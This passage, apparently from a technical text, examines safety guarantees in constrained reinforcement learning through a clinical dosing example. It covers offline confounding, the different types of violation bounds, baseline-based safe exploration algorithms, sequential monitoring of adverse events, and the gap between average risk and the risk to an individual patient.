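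Both approaches assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcomes. Suppose half of the patients are frail, with a daily bleeding risk of 1.8% on the high dose, and the other half are robust, with a risk of 0.2%. Doctors can see who is frail but do not record it, and they give the high dose only to robust patients. As more records are added, the estimated daily risk of the high dose gets closer to 0.2%, although giving it to everyone would produce a risk of 1%.

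Recorded factors can also mislead. Rhee compared a learned policy with the doctors' decisions, using a reward based on disability after three months. With one version of the reward, the estimated improvement over the doctors' decisions was 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), and a standard check suggested that only very strong unmeasured confounding could explain it. But the reward partly measured how ill patients had been on arrival. After Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from their initial condition, the improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. An indicator of adverse events could have the same problem, since sicker patients tend to have more events at any dose.

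Where the clinic cannot rule out hidden factors, it can assume a limit on their influence. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this sensitivity analysis, which produces a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. The upper end of that range must be within the safety limit. If the event probability estimated from the records is 3% and hidden factors could at most double it, the upper end is 6%, so the policy has not met a limit of 5%. The clinic must use its judgment to set the assumed limit on hidden factors, because the records cannot confirm it.

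Some algorithms that learn from records avoid actions that are rare in the data. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, calls such conservatism evidence about statistical behaviour, "not a certificate of clinical safety", because it cannot repair a confounded comparison. Agreement between several estimators is also weak reassurance, since they may share the same faulty assumption. Zhao recommends moving from records to silent trials, in which the policy runs without affecting care, and then to controlled studies. A silent trial can show how often the policy disagrees with doctors, but not what would have happened to patients if the doctors had followed it. In a controlled study, doctors may also change or ignore the policy's recommendations, in which case the measured event rate reflects both the policy and the doctors' decisions.

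## Limits during learning and over many episodes

A clinic can test a fixed policy before using it, but if it learns from its own patients, the policy keeps changing and patients bear the risk of every policy it tries. Let $p_k$ be the probability of an adverse event under the policy used in episode $k$, and $K$ the number of episodes. Safety guarantees for learning differ in which of these probabilities they bound and how they bound them.

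### From the final policy to every policy

The table lists four guarantees in order of strength. Its last column applies each guarantee, with a limit of 5%, to a clinic that alternates between a policy with an event probability of 0% and one with 10%.

| Guarantee covers | Requirement | Alternating 0% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| The final policy | $p_K \le \delta$ | Acceptable until the last episode |
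| Net violation | $\sum_k (p_k - \delta)$ grows more slowly than $K$ | Acceptable, since the sum stays near zero |
| Gross violation | $\sum_k \max(0,\, p_k - \delta)$ grows more slowly than $K$ | Unacceptable, since the sum grows by 0.05 every two episodes |
| Every policy | $p_k \le \delta$ for all $k$, with probability at least $1-\zeta$ | Unacceptable from the first 10% episode |

The weakest guarantee covers only the final policy, which is enough if all learning takes place in a simulator. In *Learning with Safety Constraints*, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) prove that, with high probability, their algorithms return a policy whose average cost exceeds each limit by at most a chosen error. With an indicator cost, a limit of 5% and an error of one percentage point, the final policy could have an event probability of 6%. The researchers acknowledge that their algorithms violate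 the constraints during learning.

A bound on net violation covers the learning period but lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The alternating clinic has an average event probability of 5%, yet half its patients face twice the limit. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that such oscillation also occurs in practice. The total harm is no greater than under a constant 5%, since both produce five events per hundred patients on average, but alternating puts all the risk on half the patients. If the clinic tossed a coin for each patient instead, every episode would have an event probability of 5%, and the clinic would satisfy even the strongest guarantee.

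Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, give an algorithm for the case where a safe policy exists but the learner does not know one. The algorithm tightens the limit early on and gradually relaxes it, which keeps the summed violation below a constant that does not depend on $K$. This sum is a net quantity, so episodes below the limit offset those above it. For the ten-dose example with a flag in the state and a margin of three percentage points, the formula for the constant gives more than a billion, even without its logarithms and hidden constants. One episode can add at most 0.95 to the sum, so the bound rules out nothing until the clinic has treated more than a billion patients.

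Gross violation sums the excess cost over the unsafe episodes only. With an indicator cost, it is the expected number of events in those episodes beyond what the limit allows. Yu and colleagues credit this measure to a 2020 paper led by Efroni, whose algorithms keep it to the order of $\sqrt{K}$. If the sum is $0.5\sqrt{K}$, the expected excess is five events in the first 100 episodes and 50 in the first 10,000. The average excess per episode falls from 5 percentage points to 0.5, but every episode may still be slightly unsafe.

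*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2025) states a similar result directly in probabilities. The system must reach a goal without entering a bad state, and the paper bounds the total shortfall across episodes from the highest achievable probability of success. No policy can exceed that probability, so other episodes cannot offset a bad one. The bound sets no fixed limit on the shortfall in a single episode.

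### How many adverse events the strongest guarantee permits

Suppose every policy meets the limit, so $p_k \le \delta$ for every patient. The clinic chooses each policy based on earlier outcomes, so the episodes are not independent, but the number of events still has a simple bound. For each patient, independently draw a number $u_k$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and let the event occur if $u_k \le p_k$. Also count a hypothetical event whenever $u_k \le \delta$. Since $p_k \le \delta$, every real event coincides with a hypothetical one, so the number of real events, $N$, is at most the number of hypothetical events. That number follows a binomial distribution because the hypothetical events are independent and each has probability $\delta$.

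This argument requires $p_k$ to be the event probability given everything that happened in earlier episodes. An average over the whole learning run is not enough. The table shows what different limits permit for 100 patients if every episode uses the full tolerance.

| Limit per episode | Expected events | Chance of at least one | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 99.4% | 9 |
| 1% | 1 | 63.4% | 3 |
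| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 |
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 4.9% | 0 |

A clinic can keep every policy's probability of an adverse event per episode within 5% and still be almost certain to see at least one. The probability of ten or more events would be 2.8%.

The confidence error must be added to these probabilities:

$$\mathbb{P}(N > m) \;\le\; \mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{Bin}(K, \delta) > m\big) + \zeta.$$

The binomial comparison holds if all policies meet the limit, and the probability that the guarantee fails is at most $\zeta$. With $\zeta = 1\%$, the chance of more than nine events is at most 3.8%. With $\zeta = 5\%$ it is at most 7.8%, so nine is no longer a 95% bound. These figures add $\zeta$ to the binomial probability. Multiplying that probability by $1-\zeta$ would be wrong because the two sources of error are not independent, since the same patients supply both the events and the data on which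 the guarantee depends. The bound on expected events also rises, from 5 to just under 6 for $\zeta = 1\%$.

A clinic that wants at most a probability $\alpha$ of any event in all $K$ episodes needs a much smaller limit:

$$\delta \le 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/K} \approx \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

For $\alpha = 5\%$ and 100 patients, the limit per patient is 0.051%, or about one in 1,950. If one percentage point of the total covers the confidence error, the limit falls to 0.041%. In the running example, ten standard doses have an event probability of 2.0%, so no plan comes close to either limit. Even if the clinic gave only standard doses, it would have an 86% chance of at least one event among 100 patients.

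The clinic can divide the total unequally among patients. By the union bound, any limits $\delta_1, \delta_2, \dots$ that add up to at most $\alpha$ are enough, and the clinic may adjust later limits based on earlier results as long as the sum stays within $\alpha$. A total of 5% covers two courses of standard doses. If the number of patients is unknown, the clinic can use the limits $\delta_k = \alpha/(k(k+1))$, which add up to $\alpha$ over infinitely many patients. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the limit is 2.5% for the first patient, 0.045% for the tenth and 0.0005% for the hundredth. The clinic can follow this schedule only if a nearly harmless policy exists.

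### Starting from a safe baseline policy

Without prior knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee a safe policy for the first patient. The zero-violation methods therefore assume that the clinic already knows a safe baseline policy that meets the limit with a margin. In the dosing example, ten standard doses leave a margin of three percentage points.

Liu and colleagues also give an algorithm for this case, OptPess-LP. It is pessimistic about costs and optimistic about rewards. Let $n$ be the number of earlier patients who received a given dose in a given state on a given day. The algorithm calculates a confidence width $\beta = \sqrt{Z/n}$, where $Z$ grows with the logarithm of $K/\zeta$, and then repeats these steps in every episode:

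1. Estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. Add $(1 + H|S|)\beta$ to every estimated cost, where $|S|$ is the number of states.
3. Calculate the baseline's expected cost with these inflated costs. If it is not below the midpoint between the baseline's true cost and the limit, use the baseline.
4. Otherwise, consider all policies whose inflated expected cost is within the limit, and use the one with the highest optimistic reward.

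The first part of the cost increase covers errors in the estimated costs. The part with $H|S|$ covers errors in the estimated transition probabilities, since the true transitions may lead to more dangerous states than the estimates suggest. With probability at least $1-\zeta$, all the confidence bounds hold together. The inflated cost of every policy is then at least its true cost, so every policy in step 4 meets the true limit.

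Pessimism alone would keep the clinic close to familiar doses, so step 4 adds a bonus to the reward of doses it has rarely tried. The bonus is larger when the baseline's margin is small. The pessimistic limit may at first exclude the best policy, and the bonus must make up for the lost return. Because policies can be random, the algorithm can try an unfamiliar dose with a small probability long before it could safely give that dose to everyone.

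Liu and colleagues limit an average cost, so "zero constraint violation" in their theorem does not mean zero adverse events. With the flag in the state and a charge of 1 at the first event, the expected total cost is the event probability. The daily charges lie between 0 and 1, and their randomness satisfies the theorem's noise condition. For a limit $\delta$, the theorem then becomes

$$\mathbb{P}\big(p_k \le \delta \text{ for all } k \le K\big) \ge 1 - \zeta.$$

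This is the strongest guarantee in the first table, and together with the binomial bound it limits the number of events over the whole learning period.

The constants make the algorithm impractical for a clinic. In the dosing example, the inflated cost of the baseline must fall below 3.5% before the algorithm tries any other policy. With $\zeta = 5\%$, this takes more than six billion patients. This is partly because the proof allows for a total cost as high as $H$, although an indicator cost never adds up to more than 1. Replacing $H$ with 1 in the cost increase would reduce the requirement to about 150 million patients. The rest comes from bounds that hold for any finite problem and so don't use facts specific to this one, such as that the daily risk depends only on the dose.

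Later work reduces the price of safety, which these papers measure as regret, the total return lost compared with always using the best policy that meets the limit. For OptPess-LP it grows in proportion to

$$\frac{H^3\sqrt{|S|^3|A|K}}{d},$$

apart from logarithms and lower-order terms, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ the baseline's margin. Yu and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE+, uses a tighter allowance for errors in the transition probabilities. Earlier proofs assumed the largest possible future cost at every step. DOPE+ instead takes account of how much future costs vary, and this variation cannot be large at every step of the same episode. The regret bound falls by a factor of $\sqrt{H|S|}$, or about 4.5 in the ten-dose example.

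Yu and colleagues show that their bound is nearly optimal if the margin $d$ is of the order of $H$. With an indicator cost, the margin is never that large, because it cannot exceed $\delta$. If the margin is three percentage points, the factor $1/d$ multiplies the regret bound by about 33.

Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study this dependence on the margin, and allow the rewards to change arbitrarily between episodes. They build on an earlier algorithm, S-OPS, which mixes the baseline with a promising new policy. Let $b$ be an upper bound on the baseline's event probability and $w > \delta$ an upper bound for the new policy. For a single limit, S-OPS uses the baseline with probability

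$$\lambda = \frac{w - \delta}{w - b}$$

and the new policy otherwise, so the average event probability is at most $\lambda b + (1-\lambda) w = \delta$.

Suppose the new policy gives one high dose and nine standard ones, and the clinic knows nothing about the high dose, so $w = 1$. With $b = 2\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the clinic can give the new policy to 3.1% of patients. After 59 high doses without an event, the 95% upper bound on the dose's risk is 5%, which lowers $w$ for the whole course to 6.7% and raises the share to 64%. In a real application, the clinic would need wider confidence bounds because it would check them after every patient. The limit also applies only to a patient's risk before random assignment. A patient assigned the new policy may face a risk of up to $w$, which is 1 for the first patients.

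If the baseline were the plan with three high doses, at 4.3%, the initial share would be only 0.7%. The baseline's margin $d$ would be 0.7 percentage points, although ten standard doses would offer a margin of three points. Zuo and Stradi call the largest available margin $\rho$. Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, meets the limit in every episode while it searches for a policy with a margin of at least $\rho/2$, then uses that policy as its baseline. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the problem, its regret grows as $\sqrt{K}/\rho + 1/(d\rho)$, and they prove that no safe algorithm can do better in the worst case. A small initial margin therefore slows only the search. But since $\rho$ cannot exceed $\delta$ for an indicator cost, a strict limit is likely to lead to high regret with any safe algorithm.

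The baseline's own risk must also be estimated. If a clinic had 20 bleeds in 1,000 courses of standard doses, the 95% upper bound would be about 2.9%, which leaves a margin of 2.1 percentage points. $\zeta$ must include the chance that this bound is wrong.

All these algorithms need a finite list of states. Vignola and colleagues extend the guarantee to continuous measurements such as position and speed. They draw many possible versions of the system's dynamics from a statistical model and accept a policy only if it meets a stricter limit in every version. The theorem requires a known bound on the error of the initial model and at least one policy that is safe by a margin under all dynamics within that bound. It also assumes normally distributed noise in every state variable, so it does not apply when the state includes a flag. Without the flag, a designer could still limit the expected number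 of unsafe steps, which gives a conservative limit on the event probability. The proof can require a very large number of samples, and the experiments used far fewer, so the guarantee does not cover them.

### Conservative Safety Critics

Neural networks do not come with confidence bounds of this kind. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) instead trains a network to overestimate danger. The method needs only a cost that is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise, and a failure ends the episode. It is one of the methods later compared with ACS.

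The critic learns from past transitions. An extra term in its training objective raises its risk estimates for actions that the current policy would take and lowers them for actions already in the data, so unfamiliar actions are rated as riskier. Before each step, the program draws up to 100 actions from the policy and takes the first one whose estimated risk is below a threshold. If none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold depends on the gap between the limit and the failure rate in the previous round of training.

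The method also restricts how far each update may change the policy, because a failure rate measured under the old policy predicts little about a very different one. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of the new policy is at most

$$\delta + \xi - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2r}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the sampling error in the old policy's failure rate, $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate, and $r$ is the limit on the update's size, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Finally, $\epsilon$ is the largest change in failure risk that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. The bound equals $\delta$ only if the other terms cancel. With a discount factor of 0.99, $r = 0.01$ and an $\epsilon$ of only 0.1 percentage points, the last term is 1.4, which is larger than any probability.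 To offset it, the critic would have to overestimate by an average of 1.4 percentage points, 14 times $\epsilon$.

In simulated tasks with wheeled, walking and arm robots, the method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar task performance. The limit in the main comparison was 3%. Even with a limit of zero, there were quite a few failures early in training. Average failures fell below the limit only after about 500 episodes, which in a clinic would leave the first 500 patients unprotected. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the early failures mainly to errors in the critic before it has seen enough data, which their theorem cannot fully account for.

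A further theorem shows that if the limit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ as transitions accumulate, the total number of failures grows only with the square root of the number of transitions. For example, a limit of $0.05/\sqrt{k}$ for patient $k$ permits 0.9 expected events among the first 100 patients and 9.9 among the first 10,000, while a constant 5% limit permits 5 and 500. In the dosing example, however, the shrinking limit would be below the 2.0% risk of ten standard doses from the seventh patient on, and no plan would meet it.

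### Counting violations at each step

Low costs on some days can also offset a dangerously high cost on another day within the same episode. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) prevents this by adding up only the positive violations at each step. A state is unsafe if its cost $c(s)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and each visit to such a state adds $c(s) - \tau$ to the total.

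Their algorithm, SUCBVI, does not require a safe baseline policy. It treats every state and action as safe until the transitions and costs it observes indicate otherwise. Working backward from the last step, it marks a state as potentially unsafe if every action there may lead to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state. It then chooses the most rewarding action among those that appear safe. The total violation grows as $\sqrt{|S|HK}$ plus a constant. If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least a fixed amount, the total stops growing with $K$, because there are finitely many dangerous transitions and the algorithm avoids each one after observing it where a safe alternative exists.

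This approach assumes that some policy never reaches an unsafe state. That suits a robot that can learn to stay away from a pool of water, but every dose in the running example carries some risk. SUCBVI would eventually observe bleeds after both doses there and mark every day as potentially unsafe. In such states it ignores the safety cost and maximizes reward, so it would end up giving the high dose every day, with an event probability of 9.6%.

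### Budgets for exploration

A clinic may instead want to limit how much worse a patient's treatment is than the one it already knows, the baseline. Most methods for such conservative exploration first run the baseline for many episodes to build up a budget of allowed loss, then use it for exploratory episodes. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) points out that this is impossible when the constraint applies to each episode, because using the baseline on earlier patients cannot make up for a worse treatment for the next.

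Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give each episode its own budget $\eta$. Let $V(s)$ be the expected future reward in state $s$ if the clinic follows its current baseline, and $Q(s,a)$ the expected future reward if it takes action $a$ once and then returns to the baseline. With high probability, every episode must satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \max\big(0,\; V(s_t) - Q(s_t, a_t)\big) \le \eta.$$

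The maximum prevents a good decision on one day from offsetting a bad one on another. The baseline also improves as data accumulate, so once the clinic finds a better treatment, it must stay within $\eta$ of that treatment.

The algorithm explores until its pessimistic estimate of the loss exceeds $\eta/2$, then follows the baseline for the rest of the episode. The other half of the budget covers the step that crosses the threshold, assuming no single action adds more than $\eta/2$ to the loss. With this rule alone, the algorithm would use up the budget in the first few days of every course, and the clinic would never learn about later decisions. To avoid this, the algorithm records the state in which it stopped exploring. In the next episode, it follows the baseline until it reaches that state again, then resumes exploring. The exploratory pieces, joined together, are equivalent to one full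 episode of unrestricted exploration, and the regret still grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

Resuming requires every policy to reach every state from every other state within half an episode on average. A flag that records a past bleed breaks this assumption, because it cannot return to 0 once it is 1.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on simulated sepsis and HIV treatment. In the sepsis task, it met the budget most of the time and violated it far less often than two standard algorithms. The HIV task has continuous states, so the program used neural networks and resumed exploration in similar rather than identical states. After 1,000 episodes, the best returns for three budgets were 3.84, 3.72 and 3.78 million, compared with 3.75 million for a conservative algorithm and 3.82 million for unrestricted exploration. The reported variation is up to 0.09 million, so these returns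 show little difference in performance.

The budget limits lost reward, but the same method could track event probability instead. If the amounts that exploratory actions add to the baseline's future event probability total at most $\eta$, the policy's event probability is at most the baseline's plus $\eta$. With a baseline of 2.0% and a budget of three percentage points, the clinic's event probability would be at most 5%. Each high dose adds about 0.8 points, so once the clinic knew this risk, the budget would allow three. For an untested dose, the clinic could not assume that a single use adds at most half the budget.

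### A test to read after every patient

Every guarantee above depends on assumptions that may be false in a real clinic, so the clinic should also monitor adverse events directly. An ordinary binomial test raises too many false alarms when it is repeated after each patient. If the true event rate were 5% and the clinic tested at the 5% level each time, an event in the first patient would raise an alarm, and so would two events among the first seven. The chance of a false alarm within seven patients would be 8.1%, and it would keep growing as the clinic treated more patients.

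A sequential test avoids this problem. Choose an alternative rate $q$ above $\delta$, start with $M_0 = 1$, and after each patient multiply by

$$\frac{q}{\delta} \text{ if an event occurred}, \qquad \frac{1-q}{1-\delta} \text{ if not}.$$

If the event probability given the past is exactly $\delta$, the average of this factor is $\delta \cdot \frac{q}{\delta} + (1-\delta)\cdot\frac{1-q}{1-\delta} = 1$. If it is lower, the average is below 1. So while the clinic meets the limit, $M_n$ does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that $M_n$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. The clinic can check $M_n$ after every patient, stop at any time and change the policy between patients, and the chance of a false alarm will still be at most $\alpha$.

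With $\delta = 5\%$ and $q = 10\%$, each event doubles the value and each event-free patient multiplies it by 0.947. At $\alpha = 5\%$ the alarm threshold is 20. Suppose patients 3, 8, 12, 17, 21 and 26 have an event:

| Patient | Events so far | Value before this patient | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.45 | 2.89 |
| 12 | 3 | 2.46 | 4.92 |
| 17 | 4 | 3.96 | 7.92 |
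| 21 | 5 | 6.74 | 13.47 |
| 26 | 6 | 10.85 | 21.71 |

The test raises an alarm at patient 26, so the clinic should stop using the current policy and return to the baseline. If the sixth event had come three patients later, the value would have reached only 18.5, and the test would have continued.

Detection takes longer when the excess is small. At a true rate of 20%, the alarm comes after 31 to 39 patients on average. At 10%, it takes 145 to 180, and about half of the events in that period exceed what the limit allows. At rates between 5% and about 7.2%, the value tends to fall, so the test may never raise an alarm. The absence of an alarm therefore does not show that the policy meets the limit. With a smaller $q$, the test detects rates just above the limit better but responds more slowly to large ones. The clinic can also run the test with several values of $q$ and average the results,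 which preserves the bound on false alarms.

A long safe period also delays detection. After 200 patients with only four events, the value is about 0.0004. If the event rate then rose to 10%, the monitor would need more than 500 further patients to raise an alarm. A CUSUM chart removes this delay by resetting the value to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But Ville's inequality then no longer applies, and a monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. With a threshold of 1,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 patients, and an increase to 10% takes roughly 300 patients to detect.

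## Whether a limit per episode protects one patient or one trajectory

Suppose a clinic has shown that its policy causes an adverse event in at most 5% of episodes, where an episode is one patient's course of treatment. The next patient's risk is then also at most 5%, as long as the clinic knows only that the patient comes from the population in which it tested the policy. Once the clinic knows more about the patient, the risk may turn out to be far higher.

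The limit applies to an average. In the definition that Wachi and colleagues give, the probability covers all the random sequences of states and actions that the policy can produce. This is the marginal risk, the event probability averaged over all patients and courses of treatment. The patient is asking about conditional risk, the event probability given what the clinic knows about this patient at this moment. Let $G$ be any part of the episodes, such as those of patients over 80 or those in which a certain blood marker appears. The marginal risk is a weighted average of conditional risks:

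$$\mathbb{P}(A) = \mathbb{P}(G)\,\mathbb{P}(A \mid G) + \mathbb{P}(\text{not } G)\,\mathbb{P}(A \mid \text{not } G), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{P}(A \mid G) \le \frac{\delta}{\mathbb{P}(G)}.$$

The bound on the right holds because the second term cannot be negative. At $\delta = 5\%$, the bound is 10% for a group containing half of the patients and 50% for a group containing a tenth of them. For a group containing one patient in twenty or fewer, the bound is at least 100%, so it does not limit the group's risk. The table shows three ways to reach an average of exactly 5%.

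| What separates the patients | Most patients | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| A trait present before treatment | 90% with a risk of 2% | 10% with a risk of 32% |
| A marker that appears during treatment | 90% with no risk | 10% with a risk of 50% |
| A coin toss by the policy | 70% with a risk of 2% | 30% with a risk of 12% |

The doctor's statement is false for the last group in every row. Even where it is true, it does not describe how the policy treats a patient who has already had an event.

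### Patients who differ from the start

A clinic can end up in the first row without intending to. In the earlier population, half the patients are frail and half are robust, with daily bleeding risks of 1.8% and 0.2% on the high dose. If the standard dose carries a daily risk of 0.2% for everyone, the plan with three high doses has an event probability of 6.6% for frail patients and 2.0% for robust ones. The average is still 4.3%, so the plan meets the limit even though the frail patients face a risk above it.

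If the policy can observe who is frail, training may reduce this difference or increase it. The Lagrangian applies the same penalty, $\lambda$, to every expected event. The best policy therefore raises a patient's risk as long as the extra return exceeds $\lambda$ times the extra risk, and two patients have equal risks only by coincidence. Suppose the standard dose works for nine patients in ten, with a 2% risk, and the rest need a much more aggressive course. The first group uses 1.8 percentage points of the 5% tolerance. The policy can use the remaining 3.2 points on the other tenth, whose risk rises to 32%.

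Exposing these patients to a 32% risk could be reasonable, since they have the most to gain and some of them would accept it. But the constraint does not depend on whether they would. The policy compares their gain with what other patients would gain from the same share of the tolerance, without accounting for what a 32% risk means to the person who bears it.

### What the clinic learns during treatment

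Patients who start out alike can diverge later. Suppose a blood marker that predicts a bleed rises by the fourth day in a tenth of patients. If the other patients had no risk, those with the marker could have a risk of up to 50% without breaking the 5% limit. If the others had a risk of 2%, those with the marker could still have a risk of up to 32%. The limit allows the policy to continue the high dose after observing the marker, because the average risk at the start of treatment already includes that risk.

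A patient's conditional risk starts at the marginal risk and ends at 1 if an event occurs during treatment or at 0 if none does. New information moves it up or down, but the average change is zero, so Ville's inequality applies as it did to the sequential test. The conditional risk reaches a level $r$ at some point in at most a fraction $\delta/r$ of courses of treatment. With a limit of 5%, it reaches 20% in at most a quarter of courses and 50% in at most a tenth.

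This protection is real but weak, and it doesn't require knowing which markers exist. The same reasoning shows that no clinic can promise every patient a conditional risk below 5% throughout, because the risk of a patient who has an event eventually reaches 100%. The clinic can, however, keep the risk low at the moments when it still has a choice.

### A coin toss before treatment

In the third row of the table, the difference in risk comes from the policy itself. The optimal policy in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* randomly picks one of at most two fixed policies before the first decision and follows it to the end. Every patient has a 5% risk before the pick, but afterwards the clinic can look up which patients have a 12% risk.

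Randomized trials also assign patients by chance, but doctors run them because they do not know which treatment is better. Here the designer knows that one policy is riskier and uses chance only to bring the average risk to the limit. The riskier policy earns more reward, so the patients assigned to it do get some benefit in exchange for the added risk.

In some problems, a limit per episode gives some episodes no protection. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* gives an example with a single decision. Trying costs 1 and succeeds half the time, while not trying costs nothing and always fails. If the task must succeed with a probability of at least 25%, the policy with the lowest expected cost tosses a fair coin to decide whether to try, even though trying every time would succeed half the time.

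The paper's simulated robots behaved the same way. They had to reach a target with at least 60% probability, and most failed trajectories ended close to where they started. In the environment that the researchers examined at several safety levels, a stricter requirement changed only how many robots stayed near the start, and the average cost of the successful trajectories remained the same. A medical policy of this kind would meet its target success rate by giving up on a random share of patients.

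Forbidding the coin toss ensures that no patient has a higher risk because of a random draw, but it reduces the average number of high doses. In the ten-dose example, the best fixed plan gives every patient three high doses and a risk of 4.3%, while the best mixture that ignores past events gives an average of 3.98 high doses.

### Treatment after a first event

The indicator cost counts only the first event in an episode, so later events add nothing to it. In the recursion in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, the policy earns a reward of $\lambda$ at the end if the trajectory is still safe. After a first event, the policy can no longer earn that reward, so it minimizes only its running cost.

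In the ten-dose example, a patient who bleeds on the second day would therefore receive the high dose on all eight remaining days. The chance of another bleed would be 7.7%, compared with 1.6% on standard doses. The risk on high doses would probably be greater in practice, since a first bleed may mean the patient is vulnerable. The paper calls such policies "controversial" for many applications, for the related reason that they may choose actions likely to violate safety when every safe action scores poorly on the objective.

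The remedy in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* is to optimize performance over safe trajectories only. This suits a drone, whose battery no longer matters once it has crashed. For a patient who has bled, it would be worse than the original problem, because neither the objective nor the constraint would depend on the rest of the treatment. The method also deliberately gives zero weight to safe trajectories above a certain cost, because otherwise the policy could remove a high-cost trajectory from the objective by making it unsafe. A second optimization can select the safest of the policies that are equally good by this measure. In a clinic, the high-cost trajectories would belong to patients who are hard to treat, and only the second optimization would protect them.

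Hiding the flag from the policy prevents it from exploiting a past event, but doctors want treatment to change after a bleed. A second constraint is more useful. Let $N$ be the number of events in the episode, and suppose that at most a fraction $\delta_2$ of patients with a first event may have another. This condition is

$$\mathbb{P}(N \ge 2) - \delta_2\,\mathbb{P}(N \ge 1) \le 0,$$

which is again a limit on an expected cost. The designer charges 1 at the second event, subtracts $\delta_2$ at the first, and replaces the flag with a counter that stops at two. The original limit must stay in force, because the policy could otherwise satisfy the new one by causing first events in patients who are unlikely to bleed again.

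### Time inconsistency

A clinic might try to protect each patient by solving the problem again every morning, with a fresh limit of 5% on the rest of the course. In the ten-dose example, the first morning's plan contains three high doses, and the clinic gives one of them that day. On the second morning, nine days remain, and four high doses fit within 5%. Every later plan also has room for at least one high dose. If the clinic always gives the high doses first, the patient receives ten of them, and the event probability over the whole course is 9.6%. Each plan met the 5% limit, but the clinic followed each one only for its first day.

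A plan is time-inconsistent if it is optimal at the start but no longer optimal when someone solves the same problem again later. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyzes the best-known example, which is from Haviv (1996). In this example, the long-run frequency of visits to bad states must not exceed 0.125. From the initial state, the process moves with probability one half into a part where this frequency is 0.2 regardless of the actions taken. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$ with two possible actions. Action $b$ gives a reward of 20 per step and a bad-state frequency of 0.1, while action $a$ gives a reward of 10 and a lower frequency.

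If the limit is applied from the start of the process, $b$ is not allowed, because the average frequency would be $0.5 \times (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15$. If the process begins at $y$, $b$ is allowed, because 0.1 is below 0.125. In medical terms, a patient in state $y$ would be denied the better drug because other patients had a complication that this patient can no longer have, while a newly admitted patient in the same condition would receive it.

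Chong and colleagues prove that the original policy is still optimal at $y$, but for a problem with a different limit. If the process reaches $y$ with probability $q$ and the risk elsewhere is $r$, the limit that remains at $y$ is

$$\delta_y = \frac{\delta - (1-q)\,r}{q}.$$

In Haviv's example this is $(0.125 - 0.5 \times 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05$, which rules out $b$. The multiplier $\lambda$ is the same at both states, so a clinic that keeps it fixed is consistent over time, but the risk it accepts varies from patient to patient. The clinic that applied a new 5% limit every morning lost control of the total risk.

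The remaining limit can also become far too loose. In a second example, Chong and colleagues consider a person who wants to keep the risk of going broke below 0.3 and who may win a lottery. If winning is unlikely enough (a probability below one in eleven is enough), the best policy is to squander the money after a win, because what happens after such a rare event hardly affects the average risk.

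Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, use a version with a 10% chance of winning. Squandering leads to bankruptcy with probability 1 after a win and 0.4 after a loss, while saving reduces these risks to 0.05 and 0.2. Their method tracks the remaining risk limit as part of the state, and they report that the resulting policy saves in both cases, with a cost of −12. This is a mistake, because squandering after a win and saving after a loss has a lower cost, −14, and its bankruptcy probability of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$ meets the limit. The formula for $\delta_y$ gives a limit of 1.2 after a win, which no probability can exceed. The corrected policy is consistent over time but bankrupts every winner, so time consistency alone does not protect individuals.

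Haviv himself proposed applying the limit to every path. In his example no policy can meet that requirement, since half of all paths have a frequency of 0.2. Chong and colleagues suggest setting a separate limit for each branch, and only where a decision can affect the outcome. At $y$, the process can no longer enter the part with frequency 0.2, so that part should not count against the choice there. Action $b$ is then acceptable at $y$ whether or not the process began there. However, the overall frequency rises to 0.15, which is above the original limit. A hospital that adopted this approach would have to accept a higher overall frequency in order to treat identical patients the same way.

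### Separate limits for groups and states

The most direct way to account for differences between patients is to set a limit for each group, $\mathbb{P}(A \mid G) \le \delta$. The plan with three high doses would then violate the limit for frail patients, because their risk under that plan is 6.6%. If the risk in every group is at most $\delta$, so is the risk in the whole population.

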